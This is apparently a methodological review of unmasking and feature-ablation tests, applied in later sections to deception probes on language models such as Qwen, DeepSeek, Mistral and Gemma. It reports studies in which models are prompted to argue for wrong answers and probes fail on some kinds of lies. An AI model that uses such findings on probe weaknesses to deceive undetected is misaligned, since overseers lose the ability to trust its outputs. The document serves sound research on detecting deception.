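The two-book version assumes there are only a few shallow differences. In *Cross-Genre Authorship Verification Using Unmasking*, Kestemont, Luyckx and colleagues (2012) tested the method where this assumption is doubtful, on five contemporary authors who wrote both prose and plays. With the original settings for words, removals and rounds, accuracy was 96.4% when both texts were prose, 84.0% when both were plays, and 77.3% when one was prose and the other a play.

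The last figure is worse than it looks, because always answering "different" would have scored 76.3%. The test judged each pair twice, once with each text held out. Across genres, 19 of the 120 judgments on same-author pairs were right. Even between plays, only 20 of 92 were.

Kestemont and colleagues suggest that some pairs of texts by one author differ in many shallow ways. The loop first had to remove characters' names, the stage direction "pause", and words such as "nodded" and "smiled", which describe in prose what a theater audience can see. Ten rounds may not clear all such differences from a pair that has many, and may also cut into the author's style in a pair that has few. The right number of removals therefore varies from pair to pair.

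They give four of the cross-genre curves in full. The last column below shows the accuracy of always naming the longer text, calculated from the number of chunks in each text.

| Pair | Same author? | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 7 | Round 10 | Always naming the longer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinter, *The Caretaker*, and Mamet, *The Old Religion* | No | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | 91.7% | 65.7% |
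| Pinter, *The Caretaker* and *The Dwarfs* | Yes | 100% | 93.7% | 81.1% | 74.8% | 70.9% |
| Mamet, *Sexual Perversity in Chicago* and *The Village* | Yes | 100% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 88.7% | 83.9% |
| Bond, *Summer*, and Wesker, *Love Letters on Blue Paper* | No | 100% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 71.9% | 51.6% |

Kestemont and colleagues count the last two pairs as failures, because Mamet's two texts stay easy to tell apart while Bond and Wesker become hard. But they had not discarded surplus chunks to balance the classes, after early trials in which unequal numbers did not seem to hurt. *The Village* supplies 104 of the 124 chunks in its pair, so a classifier that always guessed *The Village* would score 83.9%. By round ten, both same-author pairs are within five points of the level in the last column, and both different-author pairs are more than 20 points above it. Relative to that level, all four curves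 fit the original hypothesis. Four curves are too few to show that balancing would correct the results of the whole experiment, but they do show that accuracy can stay high on unequal classes even when the classifier has lost most of its ability to tell the texts apart.

Unmasking also needs a lot of text. *Generalizing Unmasking for Short Texts* (Bevendorff, Stein and colleagues, 2019) adapts it to texts of about 4,000 words, which would yield only eight chunks of 500 words. The adapted method treats each text as a pool of words and draws from it at random to fill 30 chunks of 700 words, refilling the pool whenever it runs out. Single curves are erratic, so the method averages several runs. On 80 test pairs, 83% of its "same author" verdicts were correct, and it found 59% of the same-author pairs. When it could leave the least certain half of the cases undecided, all its "same author" verdicts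 were correct, but it found only 39% of the same-author pairs.

Resampling thirty chunks of 700 words produces 21,000 words, so each word of the original appears about five times, often in both training and test chunks. Curves made in the same way can still be compared with each other, but their height isn't a reliable estimate of accuracy on new text.

In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2018) used the method to compare two classes of documents instead of two books, which is closer to the problem of detectors. They had 1,627 articles from nine publishers: three mainstream, three on the extreme left and three on the extreme right. As features were removed, accuracy fell faster for left against right than for either side against the mainstream, so they concluded that the two extremes write alike. Another result supported this conclusion: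 a classifier trained only on right-wing and mainstream articles put 74% of the left-wing articles with the right-wing ones.

In a 2017 preprint of the same paper, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues point out that all three curves fell quickly, which under the rule for books would mean that a single author wrote everything. They attribute the quick fall to the style that all news articles share, and rely only on the differences between the curves.

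They also compared fake news, real news and satire. The curve for fake against real news fell fastest, and a style-based classifier also failed to separate the two. Its F1 score for fake news, which combines the share of fake articles it caught with the share of flagged articles that were fake, was 0.46. Calling every article fake would have scored 0.56. The curves for satire fell more slowly, but they are harder to interpret because the satire came from a different collection, so some of the many differences may come from how the texts were gathered.

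Unmasking has done less well as a standalone detector. *Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition to pick the human-written text from a pair. The competition included a version of unmasking that splits each text in half and unmasks the halves against each other, on the assumption that a language model's writing is more uniform than a person's. On the main test set it scored 0.651, averaged over five measures, while a baseline that compared only the lengths of the texts scored 0.602. Over all 70 test variants, some of which had very short or altered texts, unmasking scored 0.467 and the length baseline 0.604.

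### Running the loop on honest and deceptive answers

To test a deception detector, the experimenter replaces the two sets of chunks with honest and deceptive answers. If the curve falls quickly, a few features separate the classes, which is a warning sign if those features are shallow.

1. Put all answers that share a question, scenario, persona or conversation into one group, and keep each group within a single fold.
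2. Choose the features, at most a few hundred to begin with, and put them on a common scale so that their weights are comparable.
3. Discard surplus examples at random until the classes are equal in size.
4. Train a linear classifier with cross-validation and record its accuracy and AUROC on the held-out groups.
5. In each fold, remove the *k* features with the largest positive weights and the *k* with the largest negative weights, using only the training data to choose them. Write down which features went.
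6. Retrain on the remaining features and return to step 4, until the score is near chance or the features run out. (Freezing the classifier instead of retraining it answers a different question, which the next section takes up.)
7. Repeat from step 3 about ten times with new random draws, and plot the average score against the number of features removed.
8. Run the same loop, with the same settings, on at least one other pair of classes.

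The grouping in step 1 departs from the original method. Koppel and Schler put chunks of the same book in both the training and test data because their question was about that book, but a detector has to work on new scenarios. If one scenario involves a security breach and all its answers are deceptive, a classifier can learn the word "breach", which will inflate its test accuracy if answers from that scenario are in both the training and test data. Potthast and colleagues avoided a similar problem in their ordinary classifiers by testing on publishers absent from the training data.

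The features should include the cues the experimenter already suspects, such as length, negation, hedging and punctuation, along with common words and word pairs. A test for shallow cues should also keep features that occur in only one class, because a phrase that occurs only in deceptive answers may be the worst leak in the dataset. Potthast and colleagues dropped such features to help their classifiers work on new articles, but here that filter would delete the phrase before the first round.

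One cue can also be spread across many features. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Two Paradigms of LLM Detection*, found that words in human texts average 5.1 characters in six datasets, while words in some AI-written texts in one of those datasets average 6.1. They conclude that word length alone would separate the classes remarkably well there. A loop that starts with the 250 most common words has no single feature for word length, so it would have to remove the cue one word at a time. The curve would fall slowly, which would wrongly suggest a deep difference between the classes. Adding average word length as a feature makes the cue visible in the list of removals, but the word features still carry some of it. The problem is worse for probes, because a simple property of the text can affect thousands of activations. Experimenters usually remove whole directions from the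 activations instead, as described in a section below.

The step size, *k*, determines how much detail the curve shows. If detector A lost six features in the first round (its three strong cues and three weak ones), it would drop from 96.1% to 61.9%. Detector B would still be at 94.9%, so the two detectors would still look different, but A's curve would not show whether it had relied on one strong cue or six. After trying several hundred combinations of settings, Bevendorff and colleagues recommended removing 5 to 20 features a round from a starting set of 250 to 400. With only a dozen features, it makes sense to remove them one at a time.

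The names in step 5 are more useful than the weights. Kestemont and colleagues noticed that words removed in late rounds tended to have larger weights than words removed early, even though the later words were less useful for telling the texts apart. Once the good features are gone, the classifier overfits to whatever is left, so a large weight in round nine doesn't show that a feature is important.

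Koppel and Schler could learn what a fast fall looks like from books whose authors they knew, but detectors have no comparable reference. Their thresholds of 89% and 16 points were set for nineteenth-century books, 250 words and six removals a round, and there is no reason to expect them to fit a set of staged lies. With only one curve, an experimenter can see that performance falls but can't tell whether the fall is fast. Step 8 adds a second pair of classes, such as honest answers written in two different styles, which at least provides a curve for comparison.

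## Reading the curve and the errors to rule out

A curve that falls from 96% to 62% may reflect the loss of a few cues, the damage that removal does to any input, or luck. A flat curve is equally hard to interpret.

### Putting numbers on a curve

The simplest summary is the drop after *k* removals, which is the starting score minus the score at that point. Another is the number of removals needed to halve the margin over chance. Detectors A and B from the calculation above both start at 96.1%, or 46.1 points above chance, so each has lost half its margin when its score falls to 73.0%.

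A third summary uses the whole curve. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, removed regions of images from most to least important and averaged the drop over all steps. They call the result the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = (1 / (*L* + 1)) × Σ (*f*₀ − *f*ₖ), summed over *k* = 0 to *L*,

where *f*₀ is the score on the intact input, *f*ₖ is the score after *k* removals and *L* is the last step. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, measure the area under the curve instead, so a fast fall gives a high number on the first measure and a low one on the second.

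| Summary | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop after 3 removals | 33.7 points | 0.6 points |
| Removals needed to lose half the margin | 3 | 38 |
| Average accuracy, 0 to 10 removals | 69.9% | 95.1% |
| Average drop (AOPC), 0 to 10 removals | 26.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Average drop (AOPC), 0 to 43 removals | 35.6 points | 10.4 points |

Areas are comparable only over the same range, as the last two rows show. A's average drop is 25 times B's over the first ten removals but only 3.4 times B's over all 43, because every detector falls to chance once it has no features left. The drop after *k* removals depends just as much on *k*.

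AUROC understates early losses even more than accuracy does. Under the same assumptions, A's AUROC falls from 0.994 to 0.980, 0.931 and 0.673 as it loses its three strong cues one by one. The first removal takes away a third of the detector's strong evidence but lowers AUROC by only 0.014.

Two detectors may also start at different accuracies. One that starts at 70% can lose only 20 points before it is guessing, so dividing each detector's drop by its starting margin over chance makes the comparison fairer, though not completely fair. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses toy models to show that the highest and lowest areas a model can produce depend on its inner workings, so comparing raw areas across models can mislead. It proposes rescaling each area between those two limits, but finding them takes a lot of computation.

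### Controls

Most detectors get somewhat worse whichever features they lose. The basic control is to remove the same number of features at random, repeat this many times, and plot the average. Three features drawn at random from A's 43 have an 80% chance of including no strong cue, so accuracy after three random removals averages 95.3%. Removing the three strongest features instead lowers it to 62.4%. For B, the random and targeted curves are identical because all its features are equally strong.

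Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, turn this comparison into a single number. They divide the area between the random and targeted curves by the area between the random curve and the score with everything removed. A value of 0 means the targeted removals lowered the score no more than random ones did, and 1 means the first removals lowered it all the way to the score with everything removed. The value is about 0.68 for A and 0 for B.

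Random removals have to resemble the targeted ones in form. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) erased half of each image in a set of bird photographs and retrained a network on what was left. The network still got 71% right when they erased scattered random pixels, but only 28% when they erased one random rectangle of the same total size. Neither choice used any knowledge of the network. In text, the equivalent mistake is to compare removing common words with removing words drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Most words in the vocabulary appear in few texts, so removing them will hardly matter. A better control draws random words that are about as frequent as the targeted ones.

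The experimenter shuffles the labels and reruns the whole loop, including the choice of features, to see what chance performance looks like. The shuffling should preserve the structure of the data. *Judging by the Cover*, for example, swapped labels only within question pairs. If the shuffled curve stays above 0.5, information is leaking from the training data into the test data. The shuffled runs also show how much scores vary by chance. With 400 test texts and equal classes, a detector that guesses at random will score between 45% and 55% in about 95% of runs, so a curve that ends at 54% may well have reached chance.

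A related check is to remove every feature and score the classifier on what is left. Madsen and colleagues did this by replacing every word with a mask, a special token that marks a gap. They note that the score can still be high, either because one class is larger or because the length of the text, which masking doesn't hide, predicts the label.

The texts used for ranking features should not be the ones used for scoring. Otherwise some features will rank highly because they happened to work on those texts, and removing them will make the curve fall faster than it would on new texts. The unmasking loop avoids this by choosing features inside each training fold.

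Labels can also leak when an experimenter uses each text's label to choose which words to remove from it. Suppose a ranking identifies "bad" as evidence of a negative review, and the experimenter masks it only in negative reviews. Any review that still contains "bad" is now positive, and a retrained classifier can learn this. Madsen and colleagues suspect that this leak is why one of their curves rose slightly after 60% of the words had been removed. Removing the same features from every text, as unmasking does, prevents this leak.

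Finally, the curve needs confidence intervals. In *Judging by the Cover*, the AUROC varied with a standard deviation of up to 0.003 across ten reshuffles of the cross-validation folds. The paper therefore does not rank the three surface features whose removal changed the AUROC by 0.005 or less. Neural networks can vary far more. One of Madsen and colleagues' networks averaged 68% over five training runs on a synthetic reasoning task, with a 95% interval from 49% to 77%, before anything was removed.

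Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accounted for chance variation in both training and test examples. They trained ten models for each condition, then resampled the models and test examples together 100,000 times. For a deception detector, it makes sense to resample whole scenarios instead of single answers, since the detector tends to get answers from the same scenario right or wrong together. The most important interval is for the gap between the targeted and random curves, with both scored on the same texts.

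### Freezing the detector or retraining it

When cues are removed from the inputs, the drop in a frozen detector's score shows how much it relied on them, but the detector may also fail simply because the altered inputs are unlike its training data. Retraining on the altered inputs fixes this problem, but it no longer tests the original detector, and the new score instead shows how well a detector can do with the remaining features.

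The choice makes no difference in the calculation for A and B because their features are independent. The best weights before a removal are still the best weights afterwards, and replacing a removed feature with its average takes one term out of the sum. The choice can matter in practice, because real features overlap and neural networks don't just add up terms.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the difference can be. Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), tests rankings of pixels by importance:

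1. Train a network, and use a ranking method to score every pixel in every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal, and after removal guided by a simple edge detector that knows nothing about the original network.

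They did this for 18 ranking methods on three image collections, which took 540 altered datasets. On ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, the original network scored 76.68%. With a random 90% of the pixels removed, the frozen network scored 0.5%, while networks retrained on the remaining tenth scored 63.53%. So most of the frozen network's drop came from its inability to handle the altered images, which still contained most of the information it needed.

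Retraining also changed which methods for ranking pixels looked reliable. Three popular methods seemed to find important pixels, because accuracy collapsed when those pixels were removed without retraining the model. After retraining, removing the pixels they picked reduced accuracy less than removing random ones. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better than random selection.

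This result matters for anyone testing a detector. Hooker and colleagues took the network as given and used ROAR's curve to judge the ranking, whereas the ablation test uses the same kind of curve to judge the detector and takes the ranking as given. A flat curve may therefore mean only that the ranking was poor. A ranking method can also work on one model and fail on another. Integrated gradients, one of the three popular methods, scored 57% on Madsen and colleagues' measure for one language model trained on SNLI and −14% for another, where random removal did more damage than removal by the ranking.

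The weights of a linear detector can be used to rank its features if the features are on a common scale and do not overlap much. Neural network detectors have no such ready-made ranking, so at least two rankings are worth trying.

Retraining can also give misleading scores. Song and colleagues blurred importance maps before using them to choose which pixels to remove. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but one kind of blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. They link this to the rectangle effect, because using blurred maps removes pixels in clumps.

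A small example shows how the ROAR score can go wrong. An input has two independent coin flips, and the label equals the first. One ranking reports which flip a given model relies on, so it removes the second flip half the time. Another ignores the model and always removes the first. The second ranking scores better on ROAR because it always reduces retrained accuracy to chance, although it contains no information about the model. A steep accuracy curve after retraining therefore shows that the removed features helped predict the label in the data, but not that the detector was using them.

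It makes sense to plot both curves. If the frozen detector's performance falls and the retrained one's stays high, the original was using the removed features, but the data contain others that can replace them. If both fall, the data contain few other useful features. If the retrained detector does clearly worse than the frozen one, the retraining has probably gone wrong, since a new detector could in principle have learned the old weights.

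### Damage from the removal itself

The frozen curve is only useful if removal doesn't confuse the detector. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested how blacking out parts of a photograph affects an image classifier. As they blacked out more patches, the network increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", whatever the photograph showed. Its predictions changed quickly even when they blacked out the least relevant patches first. They call this missingness bias.

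They then removed patches according to four rankings, one of them random. All four changed the network's answers at about the same rate, so an ablation curve from this network would have been steep but meaningless. Comparing it with a random curve would have exposed the problem.

Petsiuk and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they built images up region by region. Adding an oval region to a plain background can make a classifier predict "balloon", so they started from a blurred copy of the photograph, which avoids sharp edges. When deleting regions, they still used a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings.

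Jain and colleagues largely avoided the bias by switching to a vision transformer, a network that treats an image as a set of patches, so that researchers can leave some out altogether. They remark that removing words from sentences is easy by comparison. Hase and colleagues found that it isn't so easy. They removed random words from the inputs of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, in five ways:

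- replacing each word with a mask
- telling the model's attention mechanism to ignore the word
- deleting the word and closing the gap
- setting the word's internal representation to zero
- averaging over plausible substitutes

The first two methods did the least damage. Deleting words was up to 4.7 points worse than the best method when RoBERTa classified film reviews, and zeroing was up to 10.5 points worse than masking when BERT classified them. Averaging over substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Each comparison removed the same words, so these differences come entirely from how the words were removed.

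Hooker and colleagues say that without retraining, nobody can tell whether a drop comes from lost information or from unfamiliar inputs. Hase and colleagues reply that for one particular trained model the cause is clear, because the experimenter replaced the words and the output changed. They worry instead that when inputs are unfamiliar, the change may reflect nothing the model has learned. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then masks the word to see how much it mattered. The model has never had to label a mask, so its answer depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings.

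That seems the better account for an ablation test, where the question is what this detector has learned. It also suggests a compromise between freezing and retraining. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each training example with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random, so that the model gets used to gaps. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and made the models up to 22.9 points more robust to removal. Someone building a new detector can train it this way and then test the same detector that will be used, but the extra training would turn an existing detector into a different one.

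Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, offer a repair that takes less computation and leaves the model unchanged. They measure the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class before and after random removal. The measure is Σ *p*′ ln(*p*′/*p*), summed over the classes, where *p* is a class's share of predictions before removal and *p*′ its share afterwards. If a detector flags half of all intact texts and 90% of texts with random gaps, the bias is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. If the shares do not change, it is 0. They then fit a linear correction to the model's outputs so that its predictions on damaged inputs match those on intact ones. This reduced the bias for images, medical questions and tables of patient data, and often worked better than retraining the whole model. It worked best with a separate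 correction for each fraction removed.

If a detector produces a single score, a linear correction can only shift and stretch that score, which can restore accuracy at a fixed threshold but leaves the AUROC unchanged. So when random removal hurts a detector's accuracy much more than its AUROC, the scores have probably moved together and the ranking of texts is mostly intact. That is one reason to plot AUROC for frozen detectors, even though it is insensitive near the top of its range.

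### Copies of a cue can keep the curve flat

Suppose each of A's three strong cues appears in the data as five identical features. Real data has similar overlap, since a long answer has more words, characters, commas and sentences. A's accuracy is still 96.1%, because copies add no information. If an experimenter removes four copies of each cue, twelve of the strongest features in total, and retrains, accuracy is still exactly 96.1%. A frozen detector's accuracy would drop a little, to 93.2%, because it gives each remaining copy only a fifth of the cue's original weight.

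The order of removal depends on how training divides a cue's weight among its copies. Many methods penalise large weights, so they split the weight evenly. When the loop removes one copy, the other four share the weight and each becomes stronger, so the loop tends to pick another copy of the same cue next. The curve then falls to 92.6% after five removals, 85.3% after ten and 62.4% after fifteen, which makes A look only a fifth as concentrated as it is.

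With more copies, the ranking itself becomes wrong. In the formula, a strong cue has a weight of 2 and a weak feature a weight of 0.1. If each strong cue has 25 copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.08, which is less than a weak feature gets. The loop then removes the forty weak features first, and accuracy falls only from 96.1% to 95.8%, because the three shallow cues that the classifier relies on almost entirely are still there.

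Hooker and colleagues demonstrated the problem by building a small dataset in which only four of 16 features carry information about the label. They note that the retrained curve may not move until all four are gone. They recommend measuring at many levels of removal and watching for a sudden drop, which works as long as the experimenter doesn't stop too early. The number of rounds can also matter in unmasking. When Koppel and colleagues removed six of 250 words per round, they recognised 16 of the 20 same-author pairs after five rounds, 19 after ten and all 20 after twenty.

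Ranking the features again after each removal also helps. Madsen and colleagues use the example of a review that reads "The movie is great. I really liked it." A ranking made once at the start may put "great" first and "movie" second, and removing both leaves "I really liked it", which still reveals that the review is positive. If the experimenter retrains without "great" and ranks again, "liked" should rank higher and be removed next. On the 16-feature dataset, re-ranking reproduced the ideal curve, but a single ranking did not. The unmasking loop re-ranks automatically, but as the 25 copies show, that is not enough when a cue's weight is spread thinly.

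A more direct remedy is to group correlated features and remove each group as a unit. If A's fifteen copies form three groups, removing all three lowers accuracy to 62.4%, as in the original calculation. The experimenter should compute the correlations separately within each class, because any two features that predict the label are correlated in the combined data. Two of A's strong cues, for example, are independent within each class but have a correlation of 0.5 in the combined data. Grouping features by that figure might merge unrelated cues and make a detector look more concentrated than it is.

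Grouping can also put a shallow cue together with something that matters. If deceptive answers in a dataset are longer because they contain invented details, length and invented details will fall into the same group, and removing the group won't show which one the detector relied on. The experimenter should therefore list the members of each group along with the curve.

Building the detector up from nothing avoids this problem. Petsiuk and colleagues call this insertion and recommend it alongside deletion. At each step, the experimenter adds the feature that improves the score most and retrains. A reaches 84.1% with one strong cue, 92.1% with two and 95.8% with three. Copies don't affect this result, because a second copy doesn't improve the score and the procedure skips it. B reaches only 67.9% with three features and needs 42 of its 43 to reach 95.8%.

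A flat deletion curve together with a steep insertion curve suggests a few cues with many copies. But insertion isn't always this informative. When Hooker and colleagues kept the pixels ranked most important instead of removing them, the results hardly distinguished good rankings from bad ones, probably because a random tenth of an image is already enough for a network to be fairly accurate.

### Concentrated and spurious are different properties

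A curve that passes every control shows how concentrated the evidence is, but not whether the evidence is spurious. The curve would look the same whether A's three strong features were sound signs of deception or spurious cues such as the rates of question marks, negations and hedges.

A steep curve can therefore come from a good detector. A program that uses hospital records to flag patients with a fever might depend entirely on body temperature. Removing that feature would ruin the program, but temperature is not a shortcut. Similarly, if a language model had a single internal feature that was active whenever it was about to say something it believed to be false, a lie detector ought to rely on that feature, and its ablation curve would drop sharply after one removal. Relying on a single feature does make a detector fragile, since anything that disables the feature disables the detector,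 but that is a separate problem from relying on a shallow cue.

A flat curve can come from a bad detector. All 43 of B's features could be small differences in style between two groups of writers, one of which wrote all the deceptive examples. Removing any one feature would barely lower B's accuracy, but B would still be useless on text by other writers.

Some features, such as negation in TruthfulQA, are open to dispute. An ablation shows how much a classifier relies on negation, but whether that reliance is a fault depends on what the classifier is for. If it will only judge answers to questions about popular myths, negation may be a fair clue.

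A steep curve is still a good reason to examine the removed features and to test the detector on data where the suspected cue no longer correlates with the label. Planting a cue as a positive control shows whether the procedure can find one.

### Curve shapes and what to check next

| Shape | Possible causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Falls within a few removals, while random removal does little | A few shallow cues, or a few features that really carry the concept | Read the names of the removed features, then test on data where the suspected cue does not predict the label |
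| Falls fast, and random removal does as much damage | The detector cannot handle damaged inputs, or the ranking is no better than chance | Retrain, change the method of removal, and compare how many texts the detector flags before and after random removal |
| Stays flat | Evidence spread over many features, copies of a cue, a poor ranking, or too few removals | Remove correlated features as groups, build up from nothing, try a second ranking, and plant a known cue |
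| Stays flat, then drops suddenly | The last copy of a cue has gone | Put the features removed up to the drop into groups, and remove each group first in a new run |
| Falls when frozen, stays high when retrained | The detector used the removed features but the data offer substitutes, or the removal itself confused the frozen detector | Compare the frozen curve with random removal, then look at which features the retrained detector uses |
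| Rises as features go | The pattern of gaps gives away the label, or the removed features were mostly noise | Remove the same features from every text, and run the loop with shuffled labels |
| Levels off well above chance | Unequal classes, text length or another cue outside the feature list | Balance the classes, and score the detector with every feature removed |
| Ends with an AUROC clearly below 0.5 | The remaining features point the wrong way, or the experimenter ranked features on the scoring data | Rank on separate data, and check the signs of the remaining weights |

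## Removing directions and features inside a language model

Removing features one at a time works for words, but it works badly for a probe's activations, because even a simple cue such as length can be spread over thousands of them. A linear probe scores each text by *w*·*x*, the sum of its activations *x* weighted by *w*. The score depends only on where *x* lies along one direction, *w*, so experimenters ablate a probe's evidence by removing whole directions.

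### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the standard loop for removing directions, in *Null It Out* (2020). They wanted to hide attributes such as gender from classifiers that should not use them.

1. Train a linear classifier, with weights *w*, to predict the label from the activations.
2. Replace every *x* with *x* − *w*(*w*·*x*)/‖*w*‖², where ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights.
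3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

Multiplying the new activations by *w* gives *w*·*x* − ‖*w*‖²(*w*·*x*)/‖*w*‖² = 0, so the old classifier gives every text the same score. The points where *w*·*x* = 0 form the "nullspace" of *w*, and step 2 moves each text's activations to the nearest point in it.

Suppose a classifier has *w* = (3, 4), so that ‖*w*‖² = 25. A deceptive text with activation (2, 1) has *w*·*x* = 10, and removing the *w* direction moves it to (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). An honest text with activation (−1, 0) has *w*·*x* = −3 and moves to (−0.64, 0.48). Both now score 0, but they are at different points on the remaining line, so a new classifier can still tell them apart and the loop needs a second round.

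This is unmasking with directions in place of words, except that the frozen curve is uninformative. The first round removes the probe's own *w*, so the frozen probe drops to chance immediately, whatever it had learned. Only the retrained curve varies, and it shows what any linear probe could use in the activations, which may differ from what the original probe used.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried INLP on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in many language programs. They labelled words as male or female according to their position along the line from "she" to "he". A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten directions that people had chosen, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", lowered it only to 80.7%. A small neural network still reached 85.0% after all 35 rounds, because INLP removes only information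 that a linear classifier can use.

### Why one cue can take many rounds

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. A small calculation shows that the number of rounds is a poor measure of how many directions it occupies.

Suppose a cue only raises the first of two activations by 2. Both activations also have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in one has a correlation of 0.8 with the noise in the other. The best linear classifier gives the activations weights of 1 and −0.8, because subtracting part of the second cancels the noise they share. With classes of equal size, it is right 95.2% of the time. INLP then removes the direction (1, −0.8), although the cue moved the activations along (1, 0). A retrained classifier is still right 68.0% of the time, so INLP needs another round to remove this one cue. Removing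 (1, 0) would have reduced accuracy to 50% in one round.

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found the same thing in practice. They repeated the gender experiment but projected out the direction between the two class averages. One such projection had the same effect as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. They point out that INLP's usual classifier, a support vector machine, sets its direction mostly from the examples near the boundary. They also found that adding random projections after the targeted one changed the word vectors in the same way as INLP's later rounds.

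Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out the smallest change that removes everything a linear classifier can read about a label. Their formula, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), is

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*).

Here *μ* is the average of all the activations. *W* rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction and no longer correlate, *P* keeps only the part that correlates with the label, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two classes, the formula reduces to

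*r*(*x*) = *x* − *δ* × [*δ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)] / [*δ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*δ*],

where *δ* is the difference between the class averages and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, a table of how the activations vary together. Putting *δ* in place of *x* − *μ* makes the fraction equal to 1, so the formula subtracts exactly *δ* and the two averages coincide.

Belrose and colleagues prove that when the class averages are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. This holds for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. A linear classifier's expected loss is never lower than it would be if every text sat at its class average, and if those averages are equal, the classifier would then give every text the same output. The guarantee holds on the data that the experimenter fitted the formula to, and a neural network may still recover the label.

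The choice of method can change the conclusion. Belrose and colleagues used two methods, INLP and LEACE, to erase information about 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT's activations, one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still identify parts of speech better than by guessing. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP harmed BERT's predictions most at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so an experimenter who used only INLP would have misjudged where BERT uses the information.

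LEACE is useful in an ablation test for removing a suspected cue, such as length, to see whether the deception probe still works. Applying it to the honest and deceptive labels gives no curve to interpret, because LEACE removes a two-class label in one step.

### Counting rounds as evidence of deception

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used INLP to check deception probes. They reduced multiple-choice exam questions to two options each and had Qwen and DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters write a short argument for one option. Arguments for the wrong option counted as deceptive. The probes were about 90% accurate on DeepSeek 7B and 80% on Qwen 7B and 14B, but less than 70% accurate on the smallest models.

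To check that their probes had learned deception and not features that correlate with it, Boxo and colleagues ran iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes the direction a linear probe uses, trains a new probe, and repeats. Retrained probes fell to chance after about 20 rounds on Qwen 3B and nearly 100 on Qwen 14B and DeepSeek 7B. Boxo and colleagues describe the removed directions as encoding deception.

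The count does not support that conclusion. The gender labels came from a single line between two words, and INLP still ran for 35 rounds, although one well-chosen projection would have been enough. Removing a shallow cue could therefore take just as many rounds. Larger models also have more activations per layer, so a retrained classifier can find traces of the same cue in more places. A useful comparison would run the loop on the same arguments with a label known to be shallow, such as whether the argument is longer than the median. If that also took 100 rounds, the number of rounds would have no bearing on deception.

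A separate problem is that asking for incorrect arguments may not produce true deception, as Boxo and colleagues acknowledge. They gave the models the same instructions for right and wrong options, so the prompt did not reveal the label through an order to lie, as prompts in several other datasets do. But they also told the models that persuasiveness could come before accuracy and that the argument should ignore the other option, which put the models in the position of a debater assigned a side. A probe could tell the two sides apart because one claim is false, because the argument for it is strained, or because the model assigns the text a low probability.

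Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, adopted the same check. Their result counts against it, because evidence that survived projection still misled the probes on a different kind of lie. They trained probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B with examples of outright fabrication and tested them on other kinds of lies. When a model tried to convince a user of something false about itself, an ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.84 at the deeper of two layers and the INLP version had 0.82. Moustafa and colleagues take such small losses as a sign that the evidence is partly spread out. But when models denied knowing how to do something hazardous, the same two probes scored 0.13 and 0.15, so they usually ranked lies as more honest than truthful answers.

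### Few directions, many styles

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), Sachin Kumar added directions instead of removing them. The study covers four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On data in the usual style, probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then restricted the probes to the activations' principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The scores below come from Paper Notes' summary of the study (2026).

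| Components available | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |

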